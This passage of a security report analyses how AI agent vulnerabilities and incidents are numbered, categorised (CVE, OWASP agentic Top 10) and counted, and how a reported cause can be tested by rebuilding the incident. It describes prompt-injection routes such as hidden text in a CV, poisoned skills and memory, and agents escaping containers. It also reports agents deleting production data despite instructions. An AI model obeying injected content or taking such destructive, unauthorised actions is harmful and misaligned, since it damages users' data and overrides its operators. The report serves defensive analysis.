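- Getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique is normally not a vulnerability. A new phrasing that evades an injection filter therefore gets no number unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw of its own.
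- Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, but a well-documented change by an authorised user should not.
- Products that were never publicly available should not get numbers, which excludes an agent that a company builds for itself.
- If several products are vulnerable because they follow the same specification, the count depends on whether anyone could follow it securely. If so, each known faulty implementation gets its own number. If not, there is one number for all of them. This could matter for a shared standard such as the Model Context Protocol.

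Numbering authorities still have to use judgement, and under the rules they should assign a number if they are still unsure after a reasonable effort. OpenAI (2025), which assigns numbers for its own products, limits its policy to technical security vulnerabilities and treats model safety problems separately. A CVE working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get numbers. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models.

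### Three records under the prompt injection label

In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records that cite the prompt injection weakness. Three recent records differ so much that the total is hard to interpret.

The first, CVE-2026-136267, concerns Kiro Web, an Amazon service in which agents work in a hosted development environment. Someone without an account could use crafted content to run commands in a subscriber's environment. Amazon gave the flaw two CWE labels, one for prompt injection and one for command injection, which is much older than language models. The attack also depended on the model, and the record names five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon fixed the flaw in the service, so customers had nothing to install.

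CVE-2026-126767 is much less serious. A logged-in user of REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Those instructions might help someone plan another attack, but the record doesn't describe any access to other people's data.

The third, CVE-2026-124158, affects IBM's operating system IBM i and doesn't seem to involve a language model. A program calls a library without specifying where to find it, so a user could get their own code to run with administrator privileges. The label is probably a mistake. Someone may have added a digit to CWE-427, which covers programs that search for code in places an attacker can control.

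The 32 records are therefore a poor estimate of how many agent products are open to prompt injection. At least one probably doesn't belong, and other injection flaws may appear under different CWE entries. The description in a CVE record is more useful for an inventory than its CWE label.

### The OWASP list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and it maintains a separate list for LLM applications (OWASP, 2026). The agentic list is for people who build and defend agents, and its categories are broader than CWE's. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces the agentic list with short descriptions and some incidents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) adds a mechanism and an example for each category.

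Neither account gives a strict test for assigning a category. Kumar and colleagues needed one for the Agent Incident Registry, so they specified the minimum evidence a source must contain. The table lists each flaw with that evidence and an incident or example.

| Category | Flaw | Evidence needed | Incident or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | The agent treats text it reads as instructions | An attacker's content redirected the agent's goal or actions | EchoLeak |
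| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Too few limits on how the agent uses a permitted tool | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials or authority pass too freely between tasks and agents | Abuse of credentials, identity, delegation or authorisation | Someone used an exposed release token to publish an unauthorised package version (AIR-2026-0036) |
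| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads outside components without strong verification | A component was hostile, compromised or tampered with | The malicious OpenClaw skill of January 2026 |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs code without strong validation | Code ran where it should not have been able to | Auto-GPT ran commands from a web page, which then broke out of its container |
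| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The agent trusts whatever it has stored or retrieved | Corrupted context affected later reasoning or tool use | Text planted in Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages without verifying the sender or content | Someone forged, altered, replayed or intercepted a message in transit | Constructed example: an attacker registers a fake agent that others trust |
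| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Agents act on each other's output without a check | A fault spread beyond its origin | Arguably the Hugging Face breach, in which agents shared credentials and methods |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People rely on confident output without checking it | A person relied on wrong or deceptive output and took the consequential action | A 2024 demonstration in which people acted on AI output, with over 30,000 downloads (AIR-2024-0014) |
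| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts outside its intended function or authorised scope | Harmful or deceptive behaviour outside that scope, including by an attacker's own agent | The Replit deletion |

OWASP chose the incidents for ASI01, ASI02, ASI05, ASI06 and ASI10. The choices for ASI03, ASI04, ASI08 and ASI09 are interpretations based on the registry's tests, and another analyst could choose differently.

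Sotiropoulos and colleagues name no incident for four of the ten categories (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09), although they write that the ten "are not theoretical risks". For these four, Sotiropoulos's slides use constructed scenarios, such as a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an agent reports that it has verified the policy requirements. Such risks reasonably belong in a list for designers, but an inventory entry that cites one of these categories needs separate evidence that the failure has occurred.

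OWASP's supply chain example is also debatable. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an exploit of GitHub's MCP tool, which gives agents access to code repositories. As Sotiropoulos describes it, an attacker gets the tool to return text that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. If the tool was sound and only the data was malicious, the exploit would fall under ASI01 instead by the registry's test. The distinction affects the remedy, because checking a tool's origin doesn't help when a genuine tool fetches malicious text.

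### Why one incident gets several codes

Kumar and colleagues made 964 code assignments across the 451 registry records within the list's scope, an average of 2.14 per record. Of those records, 350 have more than one code.

The main reason is that the categories describe different parts of an event. Suppose the recruiter installs a calendar skill that contains hostile instructions (ASI04). The skill writes a false note to the agent's memory (ASI06). Next month, the note makes the agent collect candidates' addresses instead of screening them (ASI01), and the agent emails the addresses to the attacker with a tool it is allowed to use (ASI02). All four codes correctly describe parts of this one attack.

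The Replit deletion could also have two codes. The agent used database access it already had, which suggests ASI02, and ignored an instruction to change nothing, which suggests ASI10. OWASP chose ASI10, which draws attention to the agent's misbehaviour and to monitoring for more of it. ASI02 draws attention to the agent's permission to delete production data. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss, whatever made the agent issue the command. Teams that assign only one code could easily miss this simpler remedy.

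ASI10 is especially broad under the registry's test because it can cover both an agent that goes wrong with no attacker involved and one that a criminal operates deliberately. The inventory's "actor or trigger" field has to distinguish these cases.

Some of the overlap comes from the coding method. The registry's rules add codes to those a curator has assigned, so looser rules would raise the average even if the incidents stayed the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the codes as a search index and warn against using their counts to rank risks. They store the dominant code first, which is good practice for an inventory too, because a team can then search by any code while counting each entry once.

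### Where the flaw is and who can fix it

The OWASP categories don't reliably show who has to fix a vulnerability. For that, it is more useful to record which of four places the vulnerability is in.

| Location | Example for the recruiter's agent | Who can fix it | Effect of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It follows instructions hidden in a CV | The model's developer | Makes the failure less likely |
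| Surrounding software | The server doesn't check who sent a command | The vendor or the company's programmers | Can remove the flaw |
| Configuration and permissions | The agent may delete applicant records | The company that runs the agent | Removes one consequence, while injection may still work |
| Supply chain of tools | A calendar skill contains hostile instructions | The supplier or registry; the company can uninstall it | Removes the component, but not damage already done |

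*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) divides CVE records more coarsely, with categories for non-AI flaws, the AI supply chain and adversarial AI. That may be enough for CVE, which mostly leaves out the permissions an operator chooses. An inventory needs to record those permissions separately.

Flaws in the model are the hardest to remove. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a review of 85 papers, concludes that training a model on examples of attacks (adversarial training) helps against known patterns but not new ones. The recruiter's company can't retrain a commercial model anyway, but it can choose another.

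NVIDIA argues that weaknesses blamed on models often belong to the application around them. For instance, when an attacker copies a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, the model is doing normal inference, and the service has failed to limit access or is returning too much detail. This is a good argument about copying, but it is less convincing for Kiro Web, where the attack depended on the model as well as on faulty software. NVIDIA releases models itself, so it has some interest in where the blame falls. A sensible compromise is to assign the repair to the software team, record the model as a precondition, and review the entry whenever the company changes models.

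Software flaws are the easiest to fix, particularly in a hosted product. Permissions are also easy to change, but people outside the company are unlikely to report risky ones. If the recruiter's administrator gives the agent the right to delete records, that counts as the user's own choice under the CVE rules, provided the setting is well documented or commonly understood. A scanner that looks up CVE numbers therefore won't find the problem. Hossain and colleagues note that separating privileges limits the worst-case damage but doesn't stop an attacker from working within the remaining permissions.

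Supply chain flaws can be accidental or deliberate. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, cite a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure doesn't measure how many skills are malicious, since some flaws are accidental. Under the CVE rules, general-purpose code written to be malicious must not get a CVE number, but a legitimate product that an attacker has corrupted may get one. A malicious skill may therefore never appear in CVE, so the company needs another way to vet what it installs. Uninstalling a malicious skill is only the first step, because the skill may already have copied credentials or written to the agent's memory.

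Many attacks involve several locations. EchoLeak, for example, depended on the model, the display software's automatic request and the list of approved sites. A useful test from CVE is to split such a case if each flaw can be fixed independently. Under this test, a defender could reasonably create linked entries for EchoLeak's automatic request and the approved list, with a different person responsible for each.

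### What "exploitable" means

A vulnerability is exploitable in a particular system if an attacker's input can reach the flaw, the other preconditions are met, and the consequence matters to someone. An entry should describe each of these conditions, because a defender can't tell what to change from "exploitable: yes" alone.

The Kiro Web flaw let an outsider without an account run commands by supplying crafted content. The preconditions included a susceptible model and some action by the user. Only someone with a login could reach the REMS flaw. It directly disclosed internal instructions, and this disclosure would matter much more if a developer had put a password in them.

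Anyone who applies for a job can reach the model behind the recruiter's agent. The attack also requires the agent to read the CV, follow its hidden text, and be able to approve candidates without a human check. If the company adds that check, the hidden text may still mislead the model, but the applicant gets an interview only if the recruiter agrees. The entry should stay in the inventory, with the check listed as the reason the vulnerability isn't currently exploitable, because somebody may later remove the check to save time.

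This information is becoming more important as AI finds more flaws. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* warns that AI companies may discover vulnerabilities faster than existing processes can handle them. According to the CVE Program (2026), participants in a July forum stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean more risk, and that exploitability, exposure and an organisation's context increasingly matter for setting priorities. A product's general severity score can't supply that context.

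When a failure involves no attacker, the team should instead ask which routine task could trigger the flaw. CVE's definition of a vulnerability is mainly about exploitation, so it doesn't clearly cover a test suite connected to a live database or many other failures without an attacker.

### Does research neglect the flaws that do the damage?

Hossain and colleagues screened 743 records from six databases and kept 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. They sorted the flaws into four layers of an agent. Perception takes in text and other input, the "brain" reasons and plans, action runs tools and code, and interaction handles communication with other agents and shared environments. Perception flaws appeared in 56 papers (66%), action flaws in four (4.7%), and flaws in the other two layers in 35 and 24. These counts add up to more than 85 because a paper can cover more than one layer.

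Hossain and colleagues conclude that research is badly misaligned with real-world risk, since the worst consequences occur when an agent acts. Their plausible explanation is that attacks on a model's input can often be studied with only API access, while studying sandbox escape requires a complete agent with working tools. Test sets for prompt injection and jailbreaking were also available earlier.

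However, the review classifies a flaw by where the attack originates. If a malicious email makes an agent delete files, the flaw falls under perception, even though the damage occurs in action. The fourteenfold difference could therefore exist even if every paper on prompt injection measured harmful tool use.

The review's tables suggest that this explains much of the difference. The table of vulnerability types cites nine different papers under the action layer, compared with four in the headline count. They include AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two test suites that plant instructions in what an agent reads and check how it then uses its tools. Both also appear under prompt injection.

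Another table counts mentions of vulnerabilities rather than papers, and its totals for the two layers are nearly equal, with 82 in action and 95 in perception. These counts also need caution. For example, the table has 41 mentions of memory poisoning, while the text reports only three papers on it. The counts cast doubt on the fourteenfold figure but are not reliable enough to replace it.

A second reviewer independently coded 15 of the papers and agreed with the first on 94% of vulnerability classifications, which is a better check than many reviews make. This shows that the two reviewers applied the scheme similarly, but not that the scheme is correct. They would agree just as often if it wrongly classified most tool misuse under perception.

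Some of the gap is probably real. Only three of the 85 papers focus on agents that execute code and ten on agents that use tools, and those counts don't depend on where an attack starts. Hossain and colleagues found no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escape. Papers on the action layer also scored lower for reproducibility than papers on perception (3.1 against 3.9 out of 5). But the search required agent-related terms, so it could have missed general research on sandboxes and access control that also applies to agents. The search also ended in December 2025, before the attacks on OpenClaw and Hugging Face.

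The evidence supports the claim that researchers have studied how hostile text gets into an agent much more than how to contain the code the agent runs, which is a narrower claim than the headline. A fair test would recode all 85 papers twice, once by where the attack enters and once by the harm the experiment measured. Until someone does that, a company whose agent executes code shouldn't assume that published research has tested a sandbox like its own, and should test its own sandbox by trying to break out of it.

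## What incident counts can and cannot show

A company whose inventory has more entries than it can fix this year will probably want to start with the most common problems. One easy way to look for them is to count the records in incident libraries. OWASP tried this for its 2026 list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models, which is separate from its list for agents, and got results odd enough to need explaining.

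### A ranking from votes and incidents

OWASP (2026) published the list on 3 August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but for this one the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told the software security company ReversingLabs that OWASP built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

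The practitioners' vote still has three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter. The project leaders gave the data less weight because one year of noisy data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes how the two measures compared for four of the ten risks.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Vote compared with incident data |
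|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the data |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the data |

The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose first place earned ten points, second place nine, and anything outside the top ten none. Prompt injection would get 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 points, while a risk that came second on both measures would get 9. Prompt injection therefore needed a large lead in the vote to stay first. If both measures were scores from 0 to 100, a risk that trailed a rival by 60 points in the data would need to lead it by more than 20 in the vote to rank above it.

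Alternatively, OWASP may have made an allowance for the low count. Invicti calls OWASP's explanation of that count the main reason prompt injection kept its place, but ReversingLabs says the 75/25 balance determined every rank. If ReversingLabs is right, the explanation didn't affect the ranking, though it is still relevant to whether prompt injection is rare.

### Do good defences explain the low count?

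OWASP attributes the small number of public prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). On this view, the public count understates a danger that companies are spending money to defend against.

When Wang and colleagues rebuilt published injection exploits, most failed against current models, though several still worked on an older one. So some attacks that would once have caused an incident probably no longer do.

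If the defence effect explains the low count, though, no incident count could challenge the first-place ranking, because a low count is taken to mean that defences are working and a high count would be taken to mean that the danger is great. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk ranks high in the data. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, more attacks should be succeeding, unless controls outside the model are stopping them.

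At least four other explanations would produce the same low count.

Classification may lower the count of prompt injection incidents. An attack like EchoLeak involves both prompt injection, which is the way in, and sensitive information disclosure, which is the result. A classifier that has to choose one category may well choose the result, since a victim's report usually describes that best. Researchers could test this with fairly little work by recoding a few hundred of OWASP's records with separate labels for cause and result. The vulnerability databases could lower the count further, because under the CVE rules a new phrasing that gets past an injection filter normally doesn't get its own number. Other libraries have similar problems. For example, MIT warns that a language model assigns its incident tracker's labels from raw reports, and that the underlying database relies on submissions.

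Under-detection is harder to test. An injected agent sends data from its own account with its own permissions, so a company may discover that applicants' addresses have leaked without ever finding the CV that caused it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report. Outsiders sometimes find agent activity whose source they can't identify. In October 2026, a volunteer writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a series on agent activity on the public internet, described what may have been agents searching historical newspapers through a web-scanning service, but neither the model nor the operator was known. The post's summary does not indicate that anyone was attacking those agents.

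Companies also keep incidents to themselves. According to a note from the AI Incident Database, a frank written account of an AI failure could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, so the companies best placed to explain failures have the most reason not to document them. Many of them instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which they don't label as records of harm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly. Many of these episodes may have been harmless, but the Agent Incident Registry has only 487 records.

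Finally, few criminals may be trying prompt injection. Stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched servers still works, so attackers have no reason to learn a less reliable method. In that case the low count would reflect attackers' current habits, which could change quickly.

Researchers would need figures that public databases lack to tell these explanations apart, especially how many injections companies blocked and how many leaks had a cause that nobody found. Until someone publishes those figures, the idea that defences are working is only a hypothesis to explain the count, and it isn't good evidence that any particular agent is secure.

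### Why misinformation ranked so high in the data

OWASP's list defines misinformation as incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated process or an agent's action. The breadth of this category must account for some of its high count. One of OWASP's sources was also a database of AI harms, which probably contains many false answers from chatbots.

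False output is also easier to notice than an injection. The person who relied on it often suffers the consequences, and may complain in public or end up in court. Kumar and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Agent Incident Registry, where 31 of the 36 records (86%) in which a person acted on an AI system's output involve realized harm, compared with 33% of the records in which the agent itself acted. A wrong answer that nobody acted on is unlikely to become a record, so this difference doesn't show that trusting a chatbot is more dangerous than giving an agent tools.

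Still, the voters do seem to have overlooked a risk. Invicti suggests that many teams picture misinformation as a user believing a fluent but wrong answer in a chat window, whereas a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call. In its invented example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The recruiter's agent could say that a qualified nurse has no licence, and the recruiter might reject her without opening the CV. This requires no attacker and no unusual permissions. A company whose inventory has no entry for misinformation should add one, whatever it thinks of OWASP's ranking.

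A low rank can also mislead. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although OWASP widened it to include programs that automatically fetch web addresses in a model's answer, which was the last step of EchoLeak. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that such a drop is relative, because other risks became more urgent. A team that worked down the list in order would address that step last, even though it was one of the most fixable parts of EchoLeak.

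### Four kinds of record in one percentage

OWASP's corpus mixes flaws that caused no harm with events that did. The Agent Incident Registry separates the two, and 184 of its 487 records (38%) involve realized harm. Kumar and colleagues break this figure down by disclosure class, which describes how an event came to light.

| Disclosure class | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 |
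| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Only 5 of the 285 records in the bottom two rows involve realized harm, compared with 179 of the 202 in the top two. The 38% therefore mostly reflects how many researchers' findings the curators collected relative to real events. If they had found another 285 disclosures and demonstrations with the same small share of harm, the overall figure would have dropped to 24% without any change in the safety of agents.

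The registry's main population excludes self-driving cars and other non-generative systems, whose records almost all involve harm, and keeps only events in which the agent took the action. Of the 336 records that remain, 81 (24%) involve realized harm.

A standard calculation that treats the records as independent gives a range of 20–29% around that figure. But records from the same source tend to resemble each other, so Kumar and colleagues grouped them by the website that supplied the first source. They then drew whole groups at random with replacement and recalculated the share, repeating this 10,000 times. This widened the range to 15–38%.

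The research site that supplied 75 of the 336 records accounts for much of this. None of its records involves realized harm, because the site's author researches vulnerabilities. Without that site, the share of records with realized harm is 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 40%, which is outside even the wider range. So neither range covers all the ways another collection could differ, and neither is an estimate of how often deployed agents cause harm.

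Uncertainty about who acted adds to this. In the larger group of 380 records in which the agent acted, the share with realized harm is 33%, but it could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one settles the debatable cases. Any of these percentages can be accurate, so a report that quotes one should also name its population.

### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

In the registry's main population, 8% of records about assistants report realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, which looks like an important warning about autonomy. The table below regroups Kumar and colleagues' counts. "Field records" are those from the wild or from failures without an attacker, and "research records" are disclosures and demonstrations.

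| Autonomy | Records | Realized harm | Field records, as a share of all | Harm in field records | Harm in research records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

As autonomy increases, the share of records with harm rises almost exactly in step with the share of field records. At every level of autonomy, harm is common in field records and rare in research records. The overall rise is therefore mainly due to researchers publishing many findings about assistants, while fully autonomous systems more often enter the registry because something went wrong. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor (here, how the event came to light) varies with both autonomy and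 harm.

Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure classes. From assistants to fully autonomous systems, the adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so they no longer rose steadily with autonomy.

The registry can't establish whether autonomy makes agents more harmful, even after adjusting for disclosure class. For approval-gated copilots, the adjustment rests on one or two field records. A more serious problem is that harm helps determine the disclosure class. If autonomous agents do delete more databases, each deletion would enter the registry as a safety failure, and holding the share of safety failures constant would remove the effect of autonomy from the comparison. Kumar and colleagues state that conditioning on class is not a causal adjustment. Settling the question would require comparing similar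 agents doing similar work with different amounts of autonomy, and counting the sessions in which nothing happened.

### A second catalogue with a different balance

Wang and colleagues built a smaller catalogue for ROGUE-AI, their project for rebuilding incidents as experiments. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, confirmed 244 against their sources, and kept 199 that met their criteria.

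| Type of evidence | Incidents | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 without an attacker, 2 prompt injection |
| Attack demonstrated on a shipped product | 89 | 76 prompt injection |
| Vendor's own evaluation | 28 | Mostly the agent's own decisions |
| Attack campaign in a threat report | 10 | Attackers |

The attacks researchers demonstrate and the incidents that happen in real use seem to involve different problems. The demonstrated injections mostly disclosed data (44 cases) or changed systems without authorisation (27). Among the 72 real-world incidents, the most common harm was data loss (32). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23), such as the wrong database or recipient, and unchecked authority (21), where the agent took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm.

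This bears on OWASP's puzzle. Wang and colleagues labelled each incident by its root cause, so mistaking results for causes can't explain why injection is so rare in their field incidents. It may be rare because defences work, because attacks go undetected, because they go unreported, or because criminals aren't interested. The last three would also help explain the contrast with deletions, because a company notices quite soon that its database has gone.

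Language models assigned the labels. One model relabelled the 72 field incidents without seeing the first labels, and for 66 of them it gave the same answer on whether there was an attacker. The same model had settled disputes in the first round, so this check is weaker than it looks. But even if all six disagreements were mistakes in the same direction, 56 of the 72 incidents would still have no attacker, and the main finding would hold.

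The registry's main population contains 44 records of realized harm in the wild and 34 of realized harm without an attacker. Excluding three cases from disclosures and demonstrations, failures without an attacker account for 44% of the harm records, compared with 86% in ROGUE-AI.

Much of the gap probably comes from how each collection treats misuse by an agent's owner. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has a category for events in the wild that covers any "observed attack, misuse, or campaign", which includes a criminal using an agent to break into other companies. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents caused by a malicious owner because they study agents that made a harmful decision, and an agent that does what a criminal asks has not gone wrong in that sense.

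This may not explain the whole gap. Excluding owners' misuse would bring the registry in line with ROGUE-AI's 86% only if it removed about 38 of the registry's 44 records of harm in the wild. That is possible, but other differences may contribute. For example, the registry starts in 2022 and ends a month earlier, and the number of failures without an attacker rose sharply in 2026. Matching the two collections record by record could settle the question.

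ROGUE-AI's rule is more relevant to the recruiter's company, which isn't planning to attack anyone with its own agent. If the company rented the agent out, the registry's wider rule would suit it better. Neither collection's balance of accidents and attacks shows which is more frequent among agents in use, because each collection covers only harmful events that people discovered and published, and that met its own rules.

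A third collection shows how much the total can depend on the rule for which incidents to include. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases of damage by agents without any attacker, about twice the registry's 92. Cyera sells data security and has a product for guarding agents, so it has an interest in a large number, though that doesn't make its cases false. The 188 shouldn't be treated as an update of the 92, and the two shouldn't be added together, because the same incident could easily be in both.

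### The Orca archive

The Orca AI Incident Archive opened to the public on 24 September 2026. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that the archive then held 354 records, dating back to December 2024, and that 127 of them involved confirmed harm. The archive rated 45 of the records "critical".

The title uses the word "incidents" broadly. Only 138 of the records are classified as incidents, while 85 are research, 70 are about policy, 46 are vulnerabilities and 15 are threat reports. Confirmed harm applies to 36% of Orca's records, which is close to the registry's 38%, but the similarity means very little because the registry has no category for policy news. If none of Orca's policy records involves confirmed harm, removing them would raise its share to 45%.

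Anyone can download the archive, which makes it useful for finding cases, but its publisher has a commercial interest in the subject. In June, OrcaRouter's *AI Agents Are Getting Socially Engineered, Says AI Threat Report 2026* (2026) announced the company's threat report together with a free firewall and guardrails for agents. Anyone who adds a case from the archive to an inventory should cite its original source and check there whether anyone was harmed.

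### Are incidents becoming more common?

Three collections with quite different rules all show steep growth.

| Collection | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | Incidents in which an agent's decision caused harm or served an attacker | 63 | 136 in ten months |
| Orca archive | Agent security records of all kinds | 121 | 232 in nine months |
| AI Hacking Incidents | Cyberattacks in which attackers used AI | 80 | 177 to 17 November |

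The last of these, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), is about AI as a tool for attackers. It rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 attacks it lists since 2023, and it has only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289. It warns that its counts "show what got noticed and written up", which may differ from what happened.

The number of harmful events very likely rose, since companies gave agents far more work in 2026, but that doesn't mean a typical agent became more dangerous. If companies run three times as many sessions as last year and agents cause twice as much harm, harm per session has fallen by a third.

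The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. The OECD notes on its incident monitor that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a failure rate either, because it depends on how much journalists write about AI, and a burst of product launches would lower it.

Changes in reporting can also be mistaken for changes in agents. ROGUE-AI's catalogue has 13 incidents without an adversary from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Over the same periods, its adversarial incidents increased only from 50 to 59. Better defences against attackers could have contributed to this difference, but so could journalists' growing interest in agents that delete things and AI companies' greater willingness to publish what went wrong in their own tests.

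### Why vendor rankings fail

The number of incidents in a library depends on three quantities:

reported incidents = sessions × chance of harm per session × chance that a harmful event reaches the library.

An incident count is the number of sessions multiplied by the rate of harm per session and the share of harmful events that become public, and a library contains only the result. Suppose vendor A's agents run 10 million sessions and cause harm once in every 100,000, for a total of 100 harmful events. Half of these become public because the vendor publishes its post-mortems and its customers complain loudly. Vendor B's agents run 1 million sessions and cause harm once in every 10,000, which also gives 100 events, but only a tenth of them become public. The library then has 50 records for vendor A and 10 for vendor B, although vendor B's agents are ten times as dangerous per session.

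In ROGUE-AI's catalogue, 53 incidents involve Anthropic's products, 50 involve OpenAI's, 22 Google's and 11 Microsoft's. Wang and colleagues think these numbers probably follow the size and openness of each company's user base. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI also include incidents in their own evaluations. A customer who chose the vendor with the fewest records might therefore be choosing the one that discloses least. Ranking vendors by incident count would also give them a reason to disclose less.

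Enkrypt AI warns on its site that the registry's counts depend on who publishes and that it has no base rates for deployed agents. But the company also suggests that the registry can turn a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" into a simple query. That query would return only a share of the registry's records. Applying that share to incidents in general would require assuming that goal hijacks are as likely to become public as other incidents, which seems doubtful because injections easily go unnoticed.

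### Inferences a team can rely on

The safest use of an incident library is to show that something has happened, which takes only one well-documented record. A company that considered an accident like the Replit deletion far-fetched should change its mind, regardless of how many similar records exist. How strongly a record supports such a conclusion depends on its source. Atherton and McGregor describe the AI Incident Database as a record of publicly documented allegations, whose editors don't adjudicate every factual claim. A team should therefore read the source before it writes "realized harm" in the evidence field.

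Counts can also set a minimum. If the labels are right and no incident is counted twice, at least 62 incidents with real harm and no attacker took place in the period ROGUE-AI covers. The true number could be a little higher or many times higher, because the count sets no maximum.

An incident library is also useful for finding gaps in an inventory, and the size of each category hardly matters for this purpose. The recruiter's company could go through ROGUE-AI's causes and ask what each would look like in its own system. A wrong target might be a rejection sent to the candidate who got the job. Unchecked authority might be an offer letter that no manager approved. If the inventory has no entry for one of these, the company has found a gap, even if the library contains only two examples of that cause.

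A company can't infer from the catalogue that wrong targets make up 23/72 of its own risk, because its agent has different tools and does different work from the agents in the catalogue, and nobody counted the sessions that ended well. For the same reasons, it can't divide its budget among categories in proportion to their number of records. OWASP's decision to give incident data a quarter of the weight is a reasonable compromise for a general list, but it rests on a judgement about how far to trust the data rather than on a calculation.

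A company also cannot conclude that a control works just because few incidents involve agents that have it. The OWASP leaders' main advice is to build systems in which nothing important breaks when the model is fooled, and according to ReversingLabs they believe they can now back this with evidence. A collection of failures is poor evidence for any defence, but the advice is still good because it follows from how language models handle instructions.

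The weakest inference from incident counts is that an attack with no recorded incidents poses no danger. Suppose that 100 agents had leaked applicants' data after reading a malicious CV, and that each case had a 1% chance of being recorded in an incident library. If the cases were independent, the library would have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing none of them. The company should therefore keep the malicious CV in its inventory, write "no known incident" in the entry's evidence field, and set the entry's priority by what the agent could do with the applicants' data.

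## Testing a reported cause by rebuilding the incident

Most incident reports give a cause, but it shouldn't be copied into the inventory as a fact, because it implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody saw. For example, saying that an agent deleted data "because the tests used the live database" implies that the data would probably have survived with a separate test database. The report can't show whether it would have.

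Reports can also give different causes for the same event. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, attributes a December 2025 outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role (an account with the wrong permissions) and says any developer tool could have had the same problem. Both explanations may be true, since the deletion would have required the decision and the permission. But they suggest different fixes, and more press coverage won't show how much either would help.

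In ROGUE-AI, Wang and colleagues test claims about an incident's cause by experiment. They rebuild the incident offline, make a second copy that lacks only the suspected cause, and run agents on both.

### The claim and the effect

A claim has five parts, shown here for the Replit deletion.

| Part | Symbol | Replit replication |
|---|---|---|
| Task | T | Fix a bug in a demo application |
| Environment | E | A code repository under a freeze |
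| Hazard | H | A test suite that uses the production database |
| Action | a* | Running the tests |
| Harm | h | Production records disappear |

For a model M, the effect of the hazard is the harm rate with it minus the harm rate without it:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

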